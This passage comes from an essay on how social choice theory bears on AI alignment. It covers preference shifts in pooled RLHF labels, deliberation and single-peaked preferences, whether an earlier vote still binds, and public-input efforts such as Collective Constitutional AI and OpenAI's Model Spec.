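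Collecting more answers doesn't necessarily prevent the reversal in a group. Suppose a group contains 100 people who always favour full answers, 100 parents who switch from full to refer after reading about an overdose, and 100 night-shift workers who switch from refer to full after finding that they can't reach a doctor at three in the morning. If the parents and the workers all switch between the first month and the second, their changes cancel out, and full has a majority of 200 to 100 in both months. But if the developers question the workers in the first month, the parents in the second, and the others in either, they will record a majority of 200 to 100 for refer. A reward model fitted to those answers would score refer higher than full by ln 2, or about 0.69.

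Random timing would avoid this on average. If each person were equally likely to answer in either month, the developers could expect 100 votes for full from the people who never changed, 50 from the parents and 50 from the night workers, for the correct total of 200. The reversal arises when the date people answer is related to how they changed. Developers can guard against it by recording dates and spreading each kind of rater evenly over the period, or by asking everyone again at the same time.

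A vote on a single day avoids the problem, so pooled RLHF may be more exposed to it than an explicit vote. Personal assistants also avoid the reversal, because a parent's out-of-date answer may mislead her own assistant but doesn't affect the night workers.

### How discussion can prevent cycles

The people in these examples change their minds without talking to one another. When people do talk, their rankings may fit together better afterward, even if they still disagree.

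Preferences are single-peaked if the options can be put in one left-to-right order such that everybody likes options less the further they lie to either side of their favourite. The painkiller policies have a natural order from most open to most protective: full, caution, refer. All three groups' rankings fitted this order before the swap. Afterwards the third group's didn't, because it put refer first and caution last, although caution lies closer to refer than full does. No other order would fit all three groups either, because with three options and no ties, single-peaked preferences never put the middle option last, and in a majority cycle each option is somebody's last choice.

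The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that single-peaked preferences rule out majority cycles. Suppose an odd number of people line up by their favourites along the shared order. The middle person's favourite beats any option to its left, because she and everyone to her right prefer it, and together they are a majority. The same reasoning applies to options to its right. This escapes Arrow's theorem by giving up unrestricted domain.

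Single-peakedness also limits how far one person's change of mind can move the result. Suppose five users want answers of different lengths, and their favourites on a scale from 0 to 10 are 2, 4, 6, 7 and 9. The majority winner is 6. If the user at 9 moves to 10, the winner stays the same. Even if she moves to 0, the winner falls only to 4, the next favourite down. The winner could still move a long way if many users shifted in the same direction.

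For a long time, scholars of discussion and scholars of voting rules worked largely apart. List (2017), in *Democratic Deliberation and Social Choice*, contrasts political philosophers, who widely accept that democracy needs reasoned discussion, with formal theorists, who have concentrated on aggregation. In 2003, John Dryzek and Christian List tried to reconcile the two approaches by arguing that discussion can help create the conditions in which aggregation works, including single-peaked preferences. They saw results such as Arrow's as a reason to discuss before voting, not as proof that democratic decisions are impossible.

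List and colleagues look for what List calls meta-agreement, which is agreement about what the disagreement is about. Their argument doesn't require people to reach the same conclusion. In 1986, Jon Elster described a more ambitious hope, that rational discussion would tend to produce unanimity and leave nothing to aggregate. List and colleagues call this naive for a population of any size.

Meta-agreement leads to single-peaked preferences in three steps. People choosing between power sources might first come to see the choice as a trade-off between cost and cleanliness. They might then learn that coal is cheap but dirty, gas is cleaner but more expensive, and wind is the cleanest and most expensive. Finally, each person would pick a favourite based on how much she cares about cost and cleanliness, and rank the other sources by their distance from it. Someone who cares most about cleanliness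 would rank wind first, then gas, then coal, while someone who cares most about cost would reverse the order.

People may also simply copy the rankings of politicians they identify with, and if the politicians' rankings are nearly single-peaked, the public's will be too. A developer who saw only the final rankings couldn't tell whether people had thought about the options or copied a politician.

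Each of the three steps can fail. *Modelling Meta-Agreement through Deliberation* (Sahrani, 2025) summarises Valeria Ottonelli and Daniele Porello's objection that meta-agreement demands more than it seems to. People must share one meaningful dimension and understand every option's place on it in the same way. If some of them value both considerations, they may start judging the options by how well they balance the two, which adds a second dimension. The last step can fail because Chloe can agree that caution lies between full and refer on openness and still, without being irrational, think it the worst policy because it neither informs people nor gets them to a doctor.

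### Evidence from deliberative polls

List and colleagues tested the idea with nine deliberative polls, which covered 13 issues. In a deliberative poll, researchers interview a random sample of the public and send its members balanced briefing material. The participants then spend a weekend discussing the issues in small groups, with moderators who try not to steer them, and questioning panels of experts and policymakers. Afterward, the participants answer the original questions again. Six of the polls were about electricity supply in Texas. The others covered the Australian head of state, the future of the British monarchy, and two local issues in New Haven, Connecticut.

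Large groups almost never have perfectly single-peaked preferences, so List and colleagues measured how close each group came. They found the largest set of participants whose rankings all fitted one order and divided its size by the number of participants. For Ana, Ben and Chloe this gives 2/3, since any two of their rankings fit one order but all three don't. That is the lowest possible score with three options and no ties, and with four options the lowest is 1/3.

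On average, the score rose by 0.101 over the weekend. The largest rise was in New Haven, where the share of participants whose rankings fitted one order on whether towns should pool property-tax revenue went from 51.5 to 80.3 per cent. List and colleagues expected discussion to make less difference where the public had already debated an issue, and the results were consistent with this. The score rose by an average of 0.141 on the seven issues with the least public attention and 0.116 on the three with a moderate amount. It fell by an average of 0.006 on the three most prominent issues, though scores there were high to begin with.

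Two findings suggest that participants didn't simply drift towards the same answer. Their first choices became more divided on nine of the 13 issues, even though their rankings fit a shared order more often. In the cases where the researchers could measure factual knowledge, the score rose by 0.147 among participants who knew more at the end and by 0.052 among the rest. Since the researchers didn't assign people to know more, the second finding doesn't prove that learning caused the change.

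An experiment within the New Haven poll is better evidence that discussion mattered. Half the participants discussed the airport first and revenue sharing second, and the other half did the reverse. In each group, the gain on revenue sharing came largely or entirely around the time the group discussed it. Reading the briefing material beforehand can't easily explain this.

In all 13 cases, one option already beat or tied with every other before the weekend, and one did so afterwards, so the polls don't show discussion removing a majority cycle at the top of a group's ranking. The evidence that discussion protects against cycles is therefore indirect. The polls show movement towards single-peakedness. List and colleagues also generated a million random profiles with three options and found that groups closer to single-peakedness were more likely to have a majority winner, which suggests that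 this movement lowers the risk of a cycle.

The winner changed in eight of the 13 cases. In one Texas poll, the number of people whose first choice was new wind or solar plants fell from 103 to 65, while the number for conservation rose from 25 to 115. In Australia, the majority winner changed from a president elected by the public to one appointed by parliament. First choices for the appointed president rose from 69 to 209. The elected president still won among 227 people who had not attended and were interviewed again, and also in a separate survey of 3,439 voters.

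A weekend of discussion can therefore make a cycle less likely and also shift participants' preferences in the same direction by enough to change the result. This shift isn't necessarily a fault, since some of it may reflect learning. The share of factual questions that participants answered correctly was about 22 percentage points higher after the weekend. But developers choosing between a quick survey and a weekend of discussion should expect the two to produce different winners fairly often.

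The political scientist William Riker, who thought cycles made the results of democratic votes largely meaningless, accepted in 1982 that discussion might give voters a common view of the political dimension, though he expected this only on "issues of minor importance". List and colleagues answer that an issue can be important without attracting much attention. How an assistant should respond to a question about a double dose is probably such an issue, so discussion might help.

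### When discussion makes cycles or spreads one person's view

In simulations, discussion can also create the cycles it is meant to prevent. Rafiee Rad and Roy (2021), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation*, modelled people who take turns announcing their rankings. After each announcement, the listeners may move towards the speaker's ranking. Discussion tended to bring groups closer to single-plateaued preferences, a version of single-peakedness in which neighbouring options can tie for first place. But when people gave much more weight to their own opinions than to others', discussion tended to produce incoherent group preferences.

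In the model, the distance between two rankings is the number of pairs they put in opposite orders. A listener who gives her own opinion weight *w* adopts the ranking that minimizes *w* × (distance from her own ranking)² + (1 − *w*) × (distance from the speaker's ranking)².

Suppose that *w* is 0.8 and Chloe starts with the ranking refer, caution, full. Ana speaks first and announces full, caution, refer, which is the exact reverse, at a distance of 3. If Chloe keeps her ranking, her value is 0.2 × 3² = 1.8. If she moves one step towards Ana, it is 0.8 × 1² + 0.2 × 2² = 1.6, which is lower, so she moves. Two moves are equally good, and the model picks one at random. Swapping refer and caution gives her Ben's ranking and makes caution the winner. Swapping caution and full produces the majority cycle.

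If she does the latter, further talk won't help. Each of the three is now 2 away from the other two. Staying put has a lower value (0.2 × 2² = 0.8) than moving one step (0.8 + 0.2 = 1.0), so nobody moves again. With this much weight on their own views, people respond only to their exact opposites, and a reasonable compromise between Chloe and Ana has left the group stuck in a cycle that didn't exist before they spoke.

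Sahrani repeated the simulations with 51 voters, three options and no ties. When the weight on people's own opinions was below 0.73, no cycles remained after discussion. Between 0.73 and 0.85, groups that had started without a cycle could end up with one, but only when Sahrani measured distance by counting pairs, as in the example above. Two other measures did not produce this effect. The danger therefore depends on the choice of distance measure, which nobody has checked against how people change their minds in these discussions.

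The effect of combining rankings also seems to depend on how stubbornness is spread across the group. In *Anchoring as a Structural Bias of Deliberation*, Rafiee Rad, Braun and Roy ran a version in which some speakers carried much more weight with their listeners than others. Incoherent group rankings appeared in fewer than one in 100,000 of their observations. A far more common problem was that people who spoke early influenced the result more than people who spoke late, although every listener followed the same rule for updating.

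In groups of three, the first speaker's original ranking was at least as close to the group's final ranking as anybody else's about 54 per cent of the time. For people who neither spoke first nor carried the most weight, the figure was about 25 per cent. In large groups the figures were roughly 36 and 8 per cent. In groups of three, carrying the most weight was a bigger advantage than speaking first, but it soon faded as groups grew. In groups of 23 or more, when the same person had both advantages, the group always ended up with her original ranking.

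Rafiee Rad and colleagues also found that the first speaker's influence often came with increases in single-plateauedness. So a group may become more coherent partly because its members have moved towards the view of whoever spoke first. If the first speaker misread the question, her mistake could spread through the group, whereas in a secret ballot the other voters' answers would probably outweigh it.

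Real discussions are richer than these models, in which people exchange rankings but never reasons. To make the model more realistic, Sahrani built a second version in which people also revise their beliefs about where each candidate stands. In simulations, this kind of discussion could reduce cycles and bring preferences closer to single-peakedness. Sahrani set up the model with data from America in One Room, a large deliberative experiment, but only 247 of the 523 participants had complete answers. The data covered policy opinions and contained no full rankings of candidates, so Sahrani had to invent the candidates and work out how people would have ranked them. The results show that discussion could have these effects, but the deliberative polls are more direct evidence that it sometimes does.

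Even successful discussion may leave a group with a difficult choice of voting rule. In *(The Impossibility of) Deliberation-Consistent Social Choice*, Adachi, Chung and Kurihara (2023) proved that no rule can meet all the conditions they think a rule should satisfy to fit with deliberation. They argue that every way of relaxing one of the conditions to escape this result compromises a core democratic value.

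For RLHF that pools raters' labels, Stanford's chapter suggests discussion before labelling to reduce noise. Discussion may help raters notice their slips, but it may also give them the same errors, which averaging many labels won't remove. Developers could record each rater's answer before and after the discussion, and divide raters into many small groups with different first speakers, so that one person's influence stays within her group.

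Discussion also helps a pooled reward model less than it helps a majority vote. In the earlier example of 100 raters split between Ana's ranking and Ben's, nobody ranked caution last, so their preferences were already single-peaked. The reward model still scored caution above the majority's favourite. Even if discussion removed every cycle among the raters, RLHF could still favour an option that most of them ranked below another.

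Systems that serve people separately don't need single-peaked preferences. As List and colleagues point out, one person's ranking without ties always fits some left-to-right order, such as the one from her favourite to her least favourite. Discussion can still help such a system by improving what each person wants, or mislead her if the first speaker is wrong. But her assistant won't change because discussion changed someone else's ranking.

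## Whether a past vote still has authority when preferences have changed

Instability can make a vote inaccurate or its result unsteady. It may also weaken people's reason for accepting the result at all.

Suppose that in January 100 users vote, 55 to 45, for an assistant to answer questions about painkillers fully rather than refer people to a doctor. The developers train the assistant accordingly, and when someone complains that it is too frank, the developers reply that its users chose this. By June, ten of the 55 have changed their minds for reasons unconnected with the assistant, so a new vote would go 55 to 45 for referring people to a doctor. The users did choose full answers in January, but most no longer want them, so the developers' reply is less convincing than it was.

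A critic can turn this into a special objection to voting. If the developers had been trying to find the best policy for people who ask about painkillers, they could weigh the ten changes of mind alongside the other evidence and still defend full answers as good for people. Developers who rely only on the vote can't make that defence.

Learning from people avoids the problem only if developers are trying to learn something people can be wrong about, such as which policy leads to fewer overdoses. When Ella changed her mind, the preferences her reward model was meant to estimate changed too. A developer who told her "this is what you asked for" would be in the same position as one who pointed to the January vote.

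The critic also has to explain why the vote bound the 45 people who opposed full answers. If the vote did bind them, its authority over them didn't depend on their wanting the result. The ten who changed their minds now oppose the result, as those 45 did in January, so their regret alone doesn't free them from it. The critic has to argue that the majority has changed, and that the rule that chose full answers would now reject full answers.

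If Ella regrets a setting on her own assistant, she can change it the same evening, but a voter who regrets her vote has to wait for the next one and then needs enough other people to agree with her.

### Votes as decisions and votes as evidence

How strong the objection is depends on what the vote was for. In procedural voting, the vote makes the result right. Friends choosing a restaurant, for example, may have no correct answer to find and need only a fair way to decide. In epistemic voting, a right answer exists whatever people think, and votes are evidence about it, as when jurors decide whether a defendant committed a crime.

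In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), Buchanan and Tullock complained that political theorists usually treated collective choice as a search for a truth that everyone would accept once fully informed. They allowed that some votes work this way but doubted that most do. They assumed that people's interests differ for reasons other than ignorance, so a theory of collective choice has to explain how people reconcile those interests.

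A change of opinion does little harm to an epistemic vote. Suppose one policy is better, the evidence beforehand favours neither, and each voter independently has a 60 per cent chance of picking the better one. A 55–45 vote for full answers then makes the odds that they are the better policy (0.6/0.4)¹⁰, or about 58 to 1. If a separate group of 100 people later voted 45–55, the combined odds would return to even.

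In the example, the same people vote twice, so the developers need to know why ten of them switched. If they had learned something that made their old answers worthless, the June vote should replace the January one. If they had all believed the same false rumour, the June vote would deserve less weight, because their errors wouldn't be independent. In either case, the January vote never had authority, because it was only evidence.

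The painkiller question combines a factual question, whether full answers cause more overdoses, with a value judgment about how much extra risk frankness is worth. Someone who switched after reading new overdose figures has corrected a mistake. But someone who switched because she now cares more about caution may have made no mistake in January, and only her kind of change fully raises the authority problem. A ballot that asks people to choose between the two policies doesn't distinguish these voters.

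### Consent to a rule

Defenders of procedural voting can reply that people consented to the procedure, and that this consent covers results they dislike. Buchanan and Tullock's distinction between choosing rules and choosing under them supports this reply. People voting under an existing rule can support the option they want, but people choosing the rule itself have to think about many later decisions. A person choosing a rule may agree to one that she knows will sometimes work against her, because she expects to gain more from it than she loses.

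Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe must settle a long series of yes-or-no questions about an assistant they share. On each question, each is equally likely to favour either answer, independently of the others. Under majority rule, Ana gets her way whenever at least one of the others agrees with her, which happens 75 per cent of the time. If a company decided without consulting them, she would get her way only half the time. So Ana has a reason to accept majority rule before she knows what the questions are.

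This reason doesn't require Ana's views to stay the same. Her 75 per cent chance is the same whichever side she takes, so she could change sides every week without making majority rule worse for her. If she later regrets one result, she may still have her original reason for accepting the rule.

Buchanan and Tullock recognised that choosing a rule is a group decision, which needs another rule, and so on without end. To avoid this regress, they required unanimity at the constitutional level, so a change in the rules counts as an improvement only if everyone in the group would agree to it. They offered this as a standard for judging rules, whether or not real constitutions arise that way. Because reaching agreement takes time and effort, people who agree unanimously about the rules may still choose rules that require less than unanimity, such as majority rule, for ordinary decisions.

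People can also stop consenting to a rule. Chloe may discover that Ana and Ben nearly always agree with each other, so her chance of getting her way is far below 75 per cent. If she stops supporting majority rule for that reason, the developers can't answer her by pointing out that she once accepted it.

People who start using the assistant later never accepted the rule. Buchanan and Tullock's standard of "conceptual unanimity" concerns what people would agree to, so it could include newcomers. But then somebody has to work out what the newcomers would accept, and the rule's authority over them doesn't come from anything they did.

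### How long a result can bind

Elections often bind people who have changed their minds. A council elected in May keeps its seats even if opinion turns against it in August, and few people think it has to stop governing. Constant elections would be expensive, and councillors need time to carry out plans that may be unpopular at first. Voters can put up with a council they no longer support partly because they know when they can next vote it out.

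If the council cancelled the next election, its old majority would soon be a weak justification for staying in office. An assistant trained on a single vote, with no date set for another, is more like that council than like one that holds regular elections. It is also less responsive than most councils, because councillors can read letters from voters and change course between elections, while the assistant's developers would have to alter its standard or retrain it.

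The developers could hold another vote, but when opinion is almost evenly split, frequent votes can produce different winners even if nobody changes her mind. In the earlier example of 1,000 voters prone to slips, B won only about two of every three votes held, although a narrow majority really supported it. If the developers held that vote every month, the winner would differ from the previous month's about four times in nine.

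The developers could reduce this by replacing a policy only after it lost two votes in a row. With B in force, it would have a one in nine chance of losing the next two votes. But the requirement would also keep an unpopular policy in place for an extra month after a real change of opinion, and like the 60-vote rule, it favours whatever is already in force. Developers can defend such a delay more easily if people agree to it before they know which policy it will protect.

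### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked members of the American public to help write rules for a chatbot. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how the researchers turned the answers into a constitution and trained a model on it.

They recruited 1,002 adults through a survey company, matching the US population by age, gender, income and region. They admitted only people who had recently read about or discussed generative AI, because participants in their pilots had submitted confused and irrelevant statements. The participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 38 each. Moderators removed duplicates and statements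 they judged hateful, irrelevant or impossible to implement, leaving 275.

The researchers chose among these using a measure called group-aware consensus. Software sorted the participants by voting pattern into two groups, of 708 and 386 people. A statement's score was the estimated share of the first group that agreed with it multiplied by the estimated share of the second. The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in the constitution that Anthropic's staff had written, which put the cut-off at about 0.72.

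The test was harder to pass than a majority vote, although *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls it a kind of majority rule, in which the principles that most participants chose would govern. Since neither group's share can be more than 1, a statement needed the support of at least 72 per cent of each group. If 95 per cent of the larger group and 70 per cent of the smaller one agreed with a statement, its score would be 0.95 × 0.70, or about 0.67, and it would fail even though about 86 per cent of all participants supported it.

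The measure protects the smaller group from being outvoted, but it also allows a small change of opinion in that group to remove a principle. If 95 per cent of the larger group and 80 per cent of the smaller one agreed with a statement, the score would be 0.76 and the statement would pass. If support in the smaller group then fell to 75 per cent, the score would be about 0.71, below the cut-off. If all of the more than 1,000 participants had voted on the statement, about 20 people changing their minds would be enough to cause this.

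The participants also didn't write the final principles. The researchers merged similar statements and turned each into an instruction, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, a 2023 blog post, says the team disagreed about whether to remove duplicates, since keeping them might have represented majority opinion better. Huang and colleagues left conflicts between principles for the model to resolve. So even in 2023, someone who objected to one of the model's answers might have been objecting to a decision the participants never made.

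The researchers then trained two small models that differed only in whether they used the public's constitution or the staff's. About half the concepts in the public's constitution also appeared in the staff's, but the public's put more weight on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities. The two models did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and the model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories tested. At the time, Anthropic's commercial assistant, Claude, used the staff's constitution. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in 2024, it said it had added one principle from this research, on respect for disability rights.

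Huang and colleagues gave a procedural reason for accepting the results. They cited Gabriel's view that people who disagree about principles may still accept the outcome of a fair process, and pointed out that every participant had an equal chance to comment and vote. This reason could still apply after participants changed their opinions, at least for a while, if they still thought the process was fair.

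But Huang and colleagues defined their goal differently, as a model whose behaviour is consistent with a public's preferences about how it should behave. By that definition, a model aligned in 2023 could stop being aligned without changing, because the public had changed its mind. Their results come from a single round of voting, so they can't show how many of the principles would have passed a year later. A later survey could have shown whether the model still met their goal, but the developers would also have needed a rule for deciding whether to remove a principle that no longer passed.

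The public that took part was also much smaller than the one an assistant serves. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 15,000 people in representative samples from five countries and found that their preferences varied widely. A fair vote among Americans gives someone in another country little reason to accept the result, even if no voter ever changes her mind.

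### Public input in 2025 and 2026

More recent exercises have mostly asked the public for advice. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to judge responses to sensitive prompts. Each participant ranked four responses to each of 5 to 20 prompts and explained the rankings. A language model ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. Its rankings matched the participants' about 80 per cent of the time, and the disagreements were concentrated in areas such as politics, sexual content and conspiracy theories.

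OpenAI turned some of the disagreements into proposed changes to the Model Spec. Internal reviewers weighed the public's preferences against safety policies and against risks the participants hadn't been asked to consider, such as mass political persuasion. They adopted some proposals and postponed or rejected others. OpenAI acknowledged that it hadn't checked the final proposals with the participants and that its methods don't yet capture how principles change over time.

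The participants never had the power to decide, so the Model Spec doesn't lose authority when they change their minds. For the same reason, OpenAI can't defend a rule by saying that the public chose it. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), anyone at the company can propose a change, and a broad group of staff from different departments approves the final text. The company invites public criticism and expects to keep revising the document, although it notes that the training of its models may lag behind. OpenAI can therefore update the rules as public opinion changes, but it decides which of those changes the rules will reflect.

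OpenAI has also tried to record why people prefer one response to another. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) paired disputed prompts with explicit criteria for judging the answers. The resulting scores helped to predict human rankings that the researchers hadn't used to produce them. Recorded reasons could help developers judge whether a past vote still has authority. If someone supported full answers because she believed that everyone could ring a pharmacist at night, developers who learned otherwise would know that her vote rested on a mistake, but they would still have to ask her what she wanted instead.

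Anthropic (2026) surveyed 51,993 Americans in November and December 2025 and said that it would repeat the survey regularly, which could show how public opinion changes. The questions were about people's hopes, fears and views on regulation, so the survey was not a vote on rules for Claude. Only 15 per cent of respondents trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, compared with 20 per cent for the federal government and 43 per cent for independent experts. A company that replaces a public vote with its own judgement therefore can't assume that the public has agreed to this.

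The current version of *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) relies mainly on Anthropic's judgement. It is presented as a statement of the company's intentions, and it acknowledges contributions from colleagues and outside reviewers. Anthropic treats the document as the "final authority" on how Claude should behave, and says publishing it lets people give useful feedback.

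*Corporations Constituting Intelligence* objects that Anthropic makes the decisions under this arrangement, and that a more thorough constitution seems to settle more questions that should stay open to democratic debate. The stated basis of Claude's constitution was never public agreement, so it survives changes in public opinion, which the critic sees as a reason to distrust the constitution. A defender of voting could add that an out-of-date vote at least shows that people once had a say, and gives them grounds for demanding a new vote.

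### Whose agreement the alternatives rest on

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would replace preferences with role-based norms, but these norms also depend on agreement, since they want "all relevant stakeholders" to negotiate and accept them. For the painkiller question, patients, pharmacists and doctors might agree that an assistant should explain the dangers of a double dose and tell people where to get urgent help. The norm would still apply to a user who was tired of warnings, much as a pharmacist's duties don't change with each customer's mood.

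A requirement that everyone actually agree to a norm is more vulnerable to changes of mind than majority voting. Suppose 100 stakeholders accept a norm, and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of rejecting it within a year. The chance that all 100 still accept it after a year is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. A majority for the same norm would almost certainly survive. The stakeholders could agree that a norm stays in force until they negotiate a new one, but defenders of voting make the same reply when they appeal to consent to a procedure.

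Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also favour contractualist approaches, which in philosophy usually base norms on principles people could reasonably accept. A stakeholder who changes her mind then hasn't necessarily undermined the norm. Her reasons are evidence about whether the norm was reasonable, and developers should weigh them as they would votes in an epistemic vote. This avoids the authority problem, but somebody has to judge what is reasonable, and people may come to reject that judgement too.

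*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI systems represent what people care about with "thick models of value", which would record how values relate to one another and why people hold them. Such a model should be able to tell a lasting value from a passing taste or an addiction, and a change that a person would endorse on reflection from one caused by pressure or manipulation. The paper's example of what rankings leave out is society's rejection of slavery, which a record of preferences would show only as a shift from one ordering to another.

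A test that separates learning from drift would help developers interpret the June vote. The change might count as learning if the ten people had thought carefully about the danger of overdoses, and as drift if an advertising campaign had frightened them. But in the second case, the developers would have to tell ten adults that their new votes counted for less because of how they had reached their opinions, and those voters could reasonably ask who had approved the test.

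Edelman and colleagues criticise attempts to correct preferences for bias because these rely on outside judgements about what counts as full information or a distorted choice, but their own test needs similar judgements. Asking what a person would endorse on reflection may not be enough, since Bob might reflect after his conversion and still endorse conspiracy theories. They say philosophical accounts of moral learning can distinguish it from changes like Bob's, and they compare their framework to a grammar, which limits what counts as a sentence without dictating what anyone says. Such a framework could leave people free to hold different values, but its limits still need a justification that people can accept. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge the approach is still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

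They do take changing agreement seriously. One of their main complaints about existing institutions is that democratic feedback and regulation take years or decades while technology changes quickly. They want people to be able to renegotiate rules faster. That is a reason to ask people again sooner, which a voting model can also do.

Designers could instead settle as little as possible in advance. If nobody can foresee what people will come to want, each fixed rule risks forbidding something they will later want. An institution designed this way would have a few firm prohibitions and leave other matters to individuals or later decisions. The Model Spec has this kind of structure, with a small set of rules that users can't override and a larger set of defaults that they can.

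If the painkiller policy were only a default, the ten people who changed their minds in June could each switch to being sent to a doctor without a vote. The firm rules would still need some authority, but there would be fewer of them to go out of date. If each rule had a 5 per cent chance of losing majority support in a given year, a constitution with 20 rules would have one rule lose support each year on average, while a constitution with four would have one lose support every five years.

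OpenAI acknowledges that a default still has influence, and somebody has to choose it. People may also stop agreeing that individuals should decide the matter for themselves. After several overdoses, 60 of the 100 users might decide that the assistant shouldn't give anyone full answers, because one person can ask on behalf of another who is at risk. Letting those 60 change their own settings wouldn't meet their objection. Buchanan and Tullock thought the important choice for any group was which decisions to make collectively and which to leave to individuals, and the 60 would be asking for this decision to be made collectively.
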